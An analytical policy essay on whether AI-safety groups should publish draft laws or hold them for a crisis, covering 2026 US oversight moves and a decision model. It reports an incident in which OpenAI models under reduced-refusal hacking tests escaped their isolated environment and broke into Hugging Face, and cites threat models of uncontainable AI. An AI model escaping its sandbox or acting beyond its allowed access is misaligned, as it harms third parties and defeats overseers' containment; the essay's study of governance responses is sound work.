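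The Trump administration introduced government review of new AI models without Congress and mostly in private. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had unusually strong hacking abilities. An executive order on June 2 set up a voluntary review of new models before release and explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, which ended public access to them. OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited until July for permission to release it widely. In August the administration finished the review framework and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing that is "voluntary"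 in name only.

A small group of officials did in about two months what Congress had not done in almost three years, which is some evidence against the view that a costly rule must circulate for years before a government can impose it. But the idea was already familiar to the companies and officials involved, who had been arguing about licensing since 2023. Export controls on model weights were not new either. The Biden administration had issued a rule on them in January 2025, which the Trump administration dropped that May.

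The private route also left the policy fragile. Six days after the export controls, four House members from both parties wrote to the Commerce Department to ask what legal authority it had used and how it had tested the models (office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In August, five Democratic senators complained that the standards were opaque (office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use such a system to reward friends and punish critics. A company that wants to challenge a decision has no published rule to cite, and the next president could quickly abandon the arrangement.

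### A ban on superintelligence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argued in *Time* that six months was not enough and that governments should halt such training worldwide and indefinitely, by force if necessary. People laughed when a reporter read part of his argument aloud at a White House briefing the next day.

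More than 30,000 people signed the pause letter, but no government adopted the pause. In October 2025 the institute organized a shorter statement that called for banning superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. The new demand was in some ways larger, but it set conditions for ending the ban and did not rely on a technical threshold that would soon be out of date.

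Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on September 23, 2026. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The proposal took 42 months to reach Congress as a bill, and it is not yet law.

In November, according to the magazine *Reason*, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Part of the idea has also appeared in a more moderate text, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican from Utah. It would let CAISI require meaningful human oversight of AI development, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The campaign for a ban may not have influenced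 that clause. Even so, members of both parties were now willing to put forward for discussion a subject that had been treated as a joke at a press briefing three and a half years earlier.

### What governments picked up after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Its popularity drew politicians' attention to AI much as an accident or other crisis would, and governments started looking for ways to respond.

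The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, mainly to regulate particular uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Legislators kept that structure and spent 2023 adding rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, including a compute threshold of 10^25 operations. The Act came into force in August 2024. As with the American food and drug law of 1938, lawmakers could add a fairly new rule late because the rest of the text had been under consideration for years.

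The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a guide to managing AI risks in January 2023, which Congress had requested two years earlier. In an executive order, President Biden told agencies to build on it. The White House also persuaded leading companies to promise outside testing of their models, though several already did such testing. Agencies and companies could take these steps without new legislation.

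Senators such as Blumenthal and Hawley took up AI licensing but could not pass it. The proposed pause in AI development got far more publicity than compute thresholds or safety institutes, but governments ignored it. Most of the proposals that advanced in 2023 already had a draft law, an agency or a working practice behind them, and publicity among voters made little visible difference.

Two of the adopted ideas were new, though. Detailed proposals for thresholds had been public for only seven months when Biden signed the order, and Britain set up its institute within a year of ChatGPT's release. Specialists who had known one another for years wrote the papers and advised the officials, and some took the new jobs. This resembled Kingdon's small, trusted policy community more than a public campaign.

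### What legislators reached for after the Hugging Face break-in

The second shock was much more like a warning shot. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* explains that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with some of their usual refusals reduced. The models found an unintended way out of the isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face over the internet.

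Legislators responded with a string of proposals over the next four and a half months. All of them are still only proposals.

| Proposal | Date in 2026 | Earlier public version | Months public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports (FRONTIER Act) | July 22 | Company policies, September 2023 | 34 |
| Power to order a shutdown (AI Kill Switch Act) | July 23 | SB 1047's shutdown rule, February 2024 | 29 |
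| Power to block unsafe models (Senate negotiators' draft) | September 14 | Blumenthal–Hawley outline, September 2023 | 36 |
| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders–Casar bill) | September 23 | Yudkowsky's essay, March 2023 | 42 |
| Liability for developers (Hawley, at a hearing) | September 30 | Blumenthal–Hawley outline, September 2023 | 36 |
| Limits on how fast AI capabilities grow (SAFE AI Act) | Early December | A post by OpenAI's leaders, May 2023 | 43 |

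Every idea in the table had been public for more than two years. Even the limit on the growth of capabilities, which Hashim and colleagues call the first of its kind in a bill, follows a suggestion that Altman and two colleagues published in 2023. Hawley was returning to an earlier position. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes him putting it in lay terms at the September hearing: "if you break it, you pay for it."

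The *texts* were much newer. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a discussion draft in early June. LawAI says the draft took months of negotiation. Obernolte had long wanted a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state AI laws, and Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos had persuaded her to take part. The printed copy of the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is time-stamped the morning after OpenAI's disclosure, so the break-in drew attention to a bill the sponsors had nearly finished.

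Other offices responded within weeks. In *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, Sabin (2026) reported in early September that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, were introducing security standards for AI agents. Their proposal fit what had happened more closely than the others did, but it addressed less of the underlying problem. On September 13, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that he had been hearing about existential risk from AI for years and doubted that everyone in Congress had. He singled out independent monitors inside AI companies as a promising idea.

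Legislators understood what kind of event this was. Hawley's hearing had "Rogue AI" in its title, and Representative Sara Jacobs justified the SAFE AI Act by pointing to models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. This somewhat supports Elmore's argument that people recognize a warning only if they have already heard the explanation.

Safety groups also made familiar requests. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other organizations, including the Future of Life Institute and Consumer Reports, wrote to Senate leaders on September 16 to ask for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that would let states set stricter rules. They called the risks catastrophic and plausibly existential but did not ask for a pause or a ban. A coalition that broad could probably agree only on requests its members had already discussed.

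The proposals became stronger as the year went on. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that also overrode state AI laws. By December the three main bills, FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI, all left stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The incidents must have helped, but the November elections may have helped too, because Democrats were due to take control of Congress afterwards.

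Strengthening the proposals reduced their bipartisan support. Obernolte, who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, is not formally a sponsor of Trahan's revised version. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer and the MONITOR Act has none. The three bills also differ enough to need considerable bargaining.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal safety standards | None that bind companies | Approval needed before release | Binding standards set by the government |
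| Who tests the models | Licensed outside organizations | Outside organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Republican sponsor | None | None | One |
| Status on December 4, 2026 | Proposed | Proposed | Discussion draft |

Four and a half months after the disclosure, Congress had passed none of these proposals. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Congress adopted the PATRIOT Act 45 days after September 11, but that attack killed nearly 3,000 people, while the break-in killed nobody. After this modest warning, familiar ideas were enough to fill the agenda but not to produce a law quickly. If Congress passes the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would start 18 months later, though the power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately.

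### Whether any hidden plan appeared

No outside safety group is known to have released a finished bill it had saved for such an occasion. This is only weak evidence that such plans don't exist, because the public might never learn of a draft given quietly to a congressional office. Three texts came close in different ways.

The AI Kill Switch Act appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow or shut them down, and would let the Homeland Security secretary order them to do so. Politico was the first outlet to see the text, on the day the bill was introduced, and reported on it in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Two days is little time to write such a bill and find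 a sponsor from each party, so Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had probably started earlier. If so, they had a private draft ready when the opportunity came, which is what advocates of holding proposals back recommend. But they were members of Congress who could introduce the bill themselves, its central idea was old, and they may have planned to release it that summer anyway.

Anthropic's draft federal bill is a better example of a text that its author did not publicize. The company had been circulating it among lawmakers when Politico published a leaked copy on October 16. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make dangerous releases legally harder to stop. Hashim wants strict rules and was not a neutral reader, but many AI safety advocates also criticized the bill. Companies often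 show drafts to lawmakers before publishing them, and nothing suggests that Anthropic was waiting for a disaster. Still, the leak meant that Anthropic could not control how people first heard of the bill, and the first detailed public account most readers saw came from its critics.

The White House's unpublished review framework is the most secret of the three and the only one in use. The people who wrote it already held office, as did those who wrote the Treasury's 2008 memo.

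The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act took the opposite approach and published a blueprint before the legal text was ready. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office released it on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Rep. Don Beyer asked experts and safety leaders for comments. A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. This timetable gave companies an early look at the plan, but it also let the sponsors learn who objected before they committed to exact wording. A group with a finished private draft could have offered it to the sponsors while they were openly asking for help.

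### The model law that was ready in 2024

Green-Lowe's group, the Center for AI Policy, had already written a bill suited to such a moment, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, and released it in spring 2024. The group's *Model Legislation* (2024) lists the bill's main parts as permits for advanced AI, hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office, and emergency powers. Another version of the page, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), ties the bill to an action plan by Gladstone AI, a company the State Department had hired to study the risks. Gladstone had consulted more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI laboratories.

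The emergency powers, the part of the proposal written most directly for a crisis, would have let the new office stop dangerous AI work at short notice. A critic in *Reason* wrote that these powers would last six months. Green-Lowe replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Publication had given an opponent something to attack, as the argument for holding proposals back predicts, but it had also exposed a misunderstanding that Green-Lowe could correct two years before anyone might have needed the powers.

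Congress did not take the bill up. In July 2024 the group acknowledged that an election year was a bad time for major legislation, and the *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) instead proposed narrower measures on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection. The group published a successor bill at the end of April 2025, built around mandatory testing of advanced systems. It ran out of money soon afterwards and closed that year.

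Much of what the model law had proposed was in bills before Congress by December 2026. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, the SAFE AI Act includes developer liability and emergency halting orders, and all three main bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The sponsors could have taken these ideas from many other sources, including the older Blumenthal–Hawley outline. When the break-in finally gave legislators a reason to want an emergency AI bill, the one from 2024 was still available, but the organization that had written it and explained it to congressional staff no longer existed.

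## Whether a crisis will come in time, and how that changes the choice

Bad timing can defeat a public campaign, as it did the Center for AI Policy's. But a held-back proposal depends entirely on timing, because it cannot become law until a policy window opens, and the window has to open while the proposal would still work.

### Why a usable crisis may not come

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht describes people who admit that their proposals are politically impossible today but expect an alarming event to change that. Leicht gives several reasons to doubt this expectation.

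AI companies may prevent small disasters but not large ones. Safeguards that stop an amateur from making a weapon won't necessarily stop a well-funded group that steals a model and removes the safeguards. The first serious attack might then be a huge one, with no smaller attacks before it to frighten legislators.

Other harms may arrive too slowly to alarm anyone. If consulting and software firms hire slightly fewer graduates each year, no single month's hiring will make the news. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) makes the same point about global institutions. It argues that major change in them requires a crisis, but that governments still find it hard to act on climate change, a slow crisis with fairly clear scientific agreement.

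People may also not realize that AI was involved. After a cyberattack, legislators might tighten the security rules for power companies but not those for AI models. The company whose model the attackers used may hold the only records of that use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, notes that oil and tobacco companies misrepresented important data while governments were deciding what to do, though it does not accuse AI companies of the same motives. Leicht proposes getting much better at tracing harm to AI quickly, which would probably require having reporting rules in force before the disaster.

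Even a disaster that everyone blames on AI can lead to the wrong remedy. A faked video that crashed the stock market would probably lead to a law on faked videos. *Will there be warning shots?*, a web page accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could respond that they must hurry to build an AI that defends against pandemics.

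*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of developers racing to build human-level AI. A catastrophe would hurt all of them, whoever caused it. If a warning shot makes them fear catastrophe more, it lowers the value of winning and of losing equally, so their reason to hurry stays the same. A developer that thinks its system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to get there first. In the model, a warning shot slows the race only if it leads governments to change what developers gain or lose, for example by making them liable for harm.

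Finally, Leicht worries that the first alarm matters most. By the second, parties will have taken positions and passed laws about something else. Similarly, France built the Maginot Line, its fortifications along the German border, in response to a real threat, and in 1940 the German army went around it.

Congress's response to the Hugging Face break-in is some evidence against this pessimism. But OpenAI said that AI was responsible, so nobody had to work that out. If AI helped cause a pandemic, people would have to work out its role without such an announcement.

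*Warning shots for AI existential risk* also discusses whether an incident would turn people against further AI development. Pandemics and cyberattacks are poor candidates, since governments could easily respond by buying more AI for defense. Discouraging readers from waiting for a crisis helps the post's case for an immediate halt to advanced AI development, but its comparison of two cyberattacks is useful. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, was less destructive but made a bigger impression. Although the attack never reached the pipeline's controls, the company stopped pumping and drivers queued for gasoline.

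Forecasters surveyed for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time for policy to adapt. They disagreed about whether warning events would lead to protective rules before AI killed a tenth of the world's population.

### What disasters have done to policy

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether disasters generally lead to better policy. It compared floods, storms, earthquakes and other disasters in 85 countries between 2007 and 2011 with changes in each country's disaster policy over the following four years. Countries had scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning.

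Neither the number of disasters nor the deaths, losses and people affected predicted policy improvement. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative. Japan reported no change after the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident, while Chile, which had also suffered unusually costly disasters, improved by 0.85 points. About three-quarters of the countries improved over the period, so policy often got better without an unusually bad disaster.

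The scores are self-reported, and a country could pass an important law without its score changing much on a five-point scale. A first AI disaster would also be unfamiliar, unlike a flood. The study is still a useful check on case histories, most of which start with a law and work back to the disaster before it.

International agreements need more than a domestic law does. Past disasters have led to them mainly when five conditions were already in place.

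| Condition | Chernobyl, 1986 | Covid-19 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted institution that can bring governments together | International Atomic Energy Agency | World Health Organization | No comparable body |
| A clear cause | Fallout from one reactor | Disputed origin | Clear for the break-in, probably unclear for a pandemic |
| Harm that crosses borders | Much of Europe | Worldwide | Depends on the incident |
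| Governments with compatible interests | Enough, despite the Cold War | Often not | Doubtful for the United States and China |
| A solution ready to use | Published guidelines | Existing health rules, but no treaty | Drafts from outside groups |

Chernobyl's reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and exactly five months later governments adopted two conventions, one on warning neighbors about nuclear accidents and one on helping each other afterwards. The International Atomic Energy Agency had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so the delegates were mostly making a familiar text binding. The Covid-19 agreement, by contrast, took more than three years to negotiate, and the United States is not part of it.

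A smaller accident can put some of these conditions in place before a larger one. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American nuclear companies set up a body to inspect one another's plants, though no treaty followed. Operators around the world copied the arrangement after Chernobyl.

This list is only a rough guide, because it draws on a handful of well-known cases and the conditions overlap. Keeping a proposal secret helps with none of the five conditions. For example, it doesn't build a trusted institution or bring governments' interests together.

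### How quickly a window can close

People at Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity. On September 11, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". Three days later, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that members did not agree on what to do. By September 16, the window for passing anything before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

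That week Senator John Kennedy planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control. He wanted to use unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. He told Everett and Gold that without it, the Senate could not pass an AI bill before the elections, and probably not in the weeks after them.

This window closed more because of the calendar than because interest faded; legislators were still writing AI bills in December. But a group that had released an unfamiliar 100-page draft on September 11 would have had three working days to explain it. Windows this short favor bills that are very simple or already well known.

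Policymakers with no time to think mostly apply what they already know. Ben Bernanke had studied the Great Depression for much of his career before he dealt with the panic of 2008. An AI policy group can prepare by choosing the one to three crises it thinks are most likely and writing down specific tasks for each, including which officials and staff to call. It should update the list about twice a year and ask what it would wish it had done before each crisis. The usual answer is getting to know those staff members, which a group can't do once a crisis starts.

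### Crises that come after the remedy has stopped working

A policy window might also open too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants governments to restrain AI.

Most plans for limiting AI development rely on the fact that training an advanced model takes far more hardware than running one. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips for training, but a few are enough to run a copy. Inspectors could plausibly watch the large clusters, but not every small one. Once a dangerous model exists, it can be copied, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone.

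Developers also need less computation over time to produce the same abilities. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years, and at the fastest rate one chip would be more than enough. A treaty that limits large clusters could therefore be useless by the time it is ready and has public support.

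Nobody knows where the point of no return is, so Barnett recommends cheap measures that would keep a later halt possible and that have to start now, before a crisis. Governments would track AI chips, keep chip production in a few places, develop ways to check what chips are doing, require companies to report what their models can do, and start sharing information with rivals.

Barnett also gives one reason for keeping quiet: governments that expect a worldwide ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Publishing the preparations without mentioning the ban would reduce this risk only a little, because a government that hears repeated calls for chip tracking can guess that a ban might follow.

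### When public circulation would also be too slow

If the danger is near, publishing may not work in time either. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) and MIT asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years at 10% or more. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a figure of 20% for the gravest risks.

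The campaign that began with the Forand bill ended with Medicare eight years later. If the yearly risk stays constant, the chance of a catastrophe during a campaign that long is about 16% on the lower figure and 30% on the higher one. Some of those catastrophes might be recoverable and create an opportunity to adopt the policy. But the risk is unlikely to stay constant while AI improves, and an advocate who expects human-level AI in two or three years can't plan on an eight-year campaign.

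Some AI proposals have needed much less time. Compute thresholds, for example, were adopted 7 to 30 months after publication. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, suggests shortening the process with a bipartisan commission. Congress used commissions to rethink intelligence policy after the Cold War and again after September 11. Baird would require independent reviewers inside AI companies immediately, before the commission reports.

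A commission gives legislators and experts a reason to argue about the same proposals at the same time, but it is fast only by government standards. The September 11 commission started work more than a year after the attacks and reported 20 months after Congress created it. A similar AI commission would use up more than half of a three-year timeline.

Short timelines therefore weaken both plans, because a crisis is less likely to come in time and a published proposal has less time to become familiar. Which plan they weaken more depends on the proposal.

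### A simple model of the choice

A small calculation can show what the choice depends on. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real bill's chances. Let:

- q be the chance that a published proposal becomes law without a crisis
- w be the chance that a usable window opens in time
- p be the chance of adoption in that window if the proposal was already public
- h be the chance of adoption in that window if its authors held it back

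A published proposal can pass without a crisis, or it can fail at first and pass in the window. A held-back proposal can pass only in the window. Publishing is therefore better when

q + (1 − q)wp > wh

Dividing both sides by w shows that holding back wins only if h is greater than q/w + (1 − q)p.

A proposal with q = 0.05, w = 0.5 and p = 0.3 has a total chance of passing of about 19% if published. Holding it back does better only if secrecy raises its chance of passing in a crisis by more than a quarter, from 30% to over 38.5% (h > 0.385).

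| Situation | q | w | p | h must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.385 |
| A timely window is unlikely | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.535 |
| The draft may leak | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.3 | About 0.46 |
| No chance without a crisis | 0 | Any | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Little time to circulate | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.15 | About 0.17 |

The leak case assumes a 30% chance that the draft leaks, which would cut its chance of adoption in the window to 0.2. If h is the chance of adoption without a leak, the average chance for a held-back draft is 0.7h + 0.06, which exceeds 0.385 only when h is above about 0.46.

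If secrecy doesn't raise the chance of adoption in a crisis (h is no higher than p), publishing is at least as good as holding back, whatever the other numbers are. Defenders of holding back therefore have to show that early publicity does lasting harm, not just that the proposal needs a crisis.

Leicht's doubts about wake-up calls matter most for proposals that could pass without one. With the starting values for q and p, if w is below about 7%, a published draft would do better than a secret one, even if the secret draft were certain to pass in a crisis. But when q is zero, w has no effect on which plan is better, because both fail without a warning shot. Someone who advocates a worldwide halt but sees no chance of it passing in normal times therefore can't choose between the plans by estimating how likely a warning shot is.

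The last row is the best case for holding back. If the crisis comes next spring, a proposal published today may have attracted opponents but few supporters, so p could be low. The held-back version then needs only a 17% chance, but an unfamiliar draft from an outside group probably wouldn't have even that.

### What the model leaves out

Publicity would raise w if Elmore is right, in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, that a warning shot moves only people who already understand the danger. If publishing raised w from 0.5 to 0.6 in the starting case, h would have to exceed about 0.44 instead of 0.385. But publicity could also lower w. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists surprise among the things that make an incident change minds, and after years of warnings a cyberattack may not surprise anyone. Advocates can also explain the danger without publishing a bill, so only part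 of this effect counts for or against publishing one.

The model also treats every version of a law as equally good, although California's SB 53 passed without the strongest parts of SB 1047. If bargaining made a published law 30% less useful than a held-back one, holding back would be the better choice in the starting case once h exceeded 0.27. If the held-back law were instead 30% less useful, because nobody had caught its mistakes, h would have to exceed 0.55, so small disagreements about quality can reverse the answer.

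A law that passes before a disaster might prevent it, while one that passes in the window comes after people have been hurt. Success through q should therefore count for more than success through w, but the model counts them equally.

A group that holds its proposal back at first can still publish it later. It could show a draft to trusted staff for six months, then publish it if no crisis has come. This limits the damage if a crisis never comes, but it gives people six fewer months to get used to the proposal.

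### Which proposals to publish and which to hold back

Proposals for incident reporting, audits, whistleblower protection and chip tracking should be made public now. They have a real chance of passing without a disaster, so waiting for one does more harm when w is small. They are also most useful if adopted before a disaster, because they can then show whether AI caused it or keep a later halt possible.

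A draft international pause or inspection treaty is worth publishing before a crisis, even though it has almost no chance of adoption without one. Other governments need time to negotiate, so they are probably much more likely to adopt the treaty when a crisis comes if officials in several countries already know the text. Advocates can publish a voluntary version and ask governments to make it binding when they are ready. The Chernobyl conventions are a good model for this.

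The arguments for waiting apply only to ideas that threaten powerful companies. Licensing and liability do threaten them, but both ideas have been public for years, so the companies already know their objections. A group that kept its own wording private would gain little surprise and lose the chance to have others correct its mistakes.

The case for withholding details is strongest for the starting date and exact level of a cap on computing power or chip exports, because companies and governments that knew them in advance could stockpile chips. It may also make sense to withhold a short emergency order that one minister or agency head can issue under an existing law. Its drafters need to persuade only a few people, who can read it in an hour, while opponents with months of notice might get the underlying power repealed. Those few people should still see the draft before the crisis.
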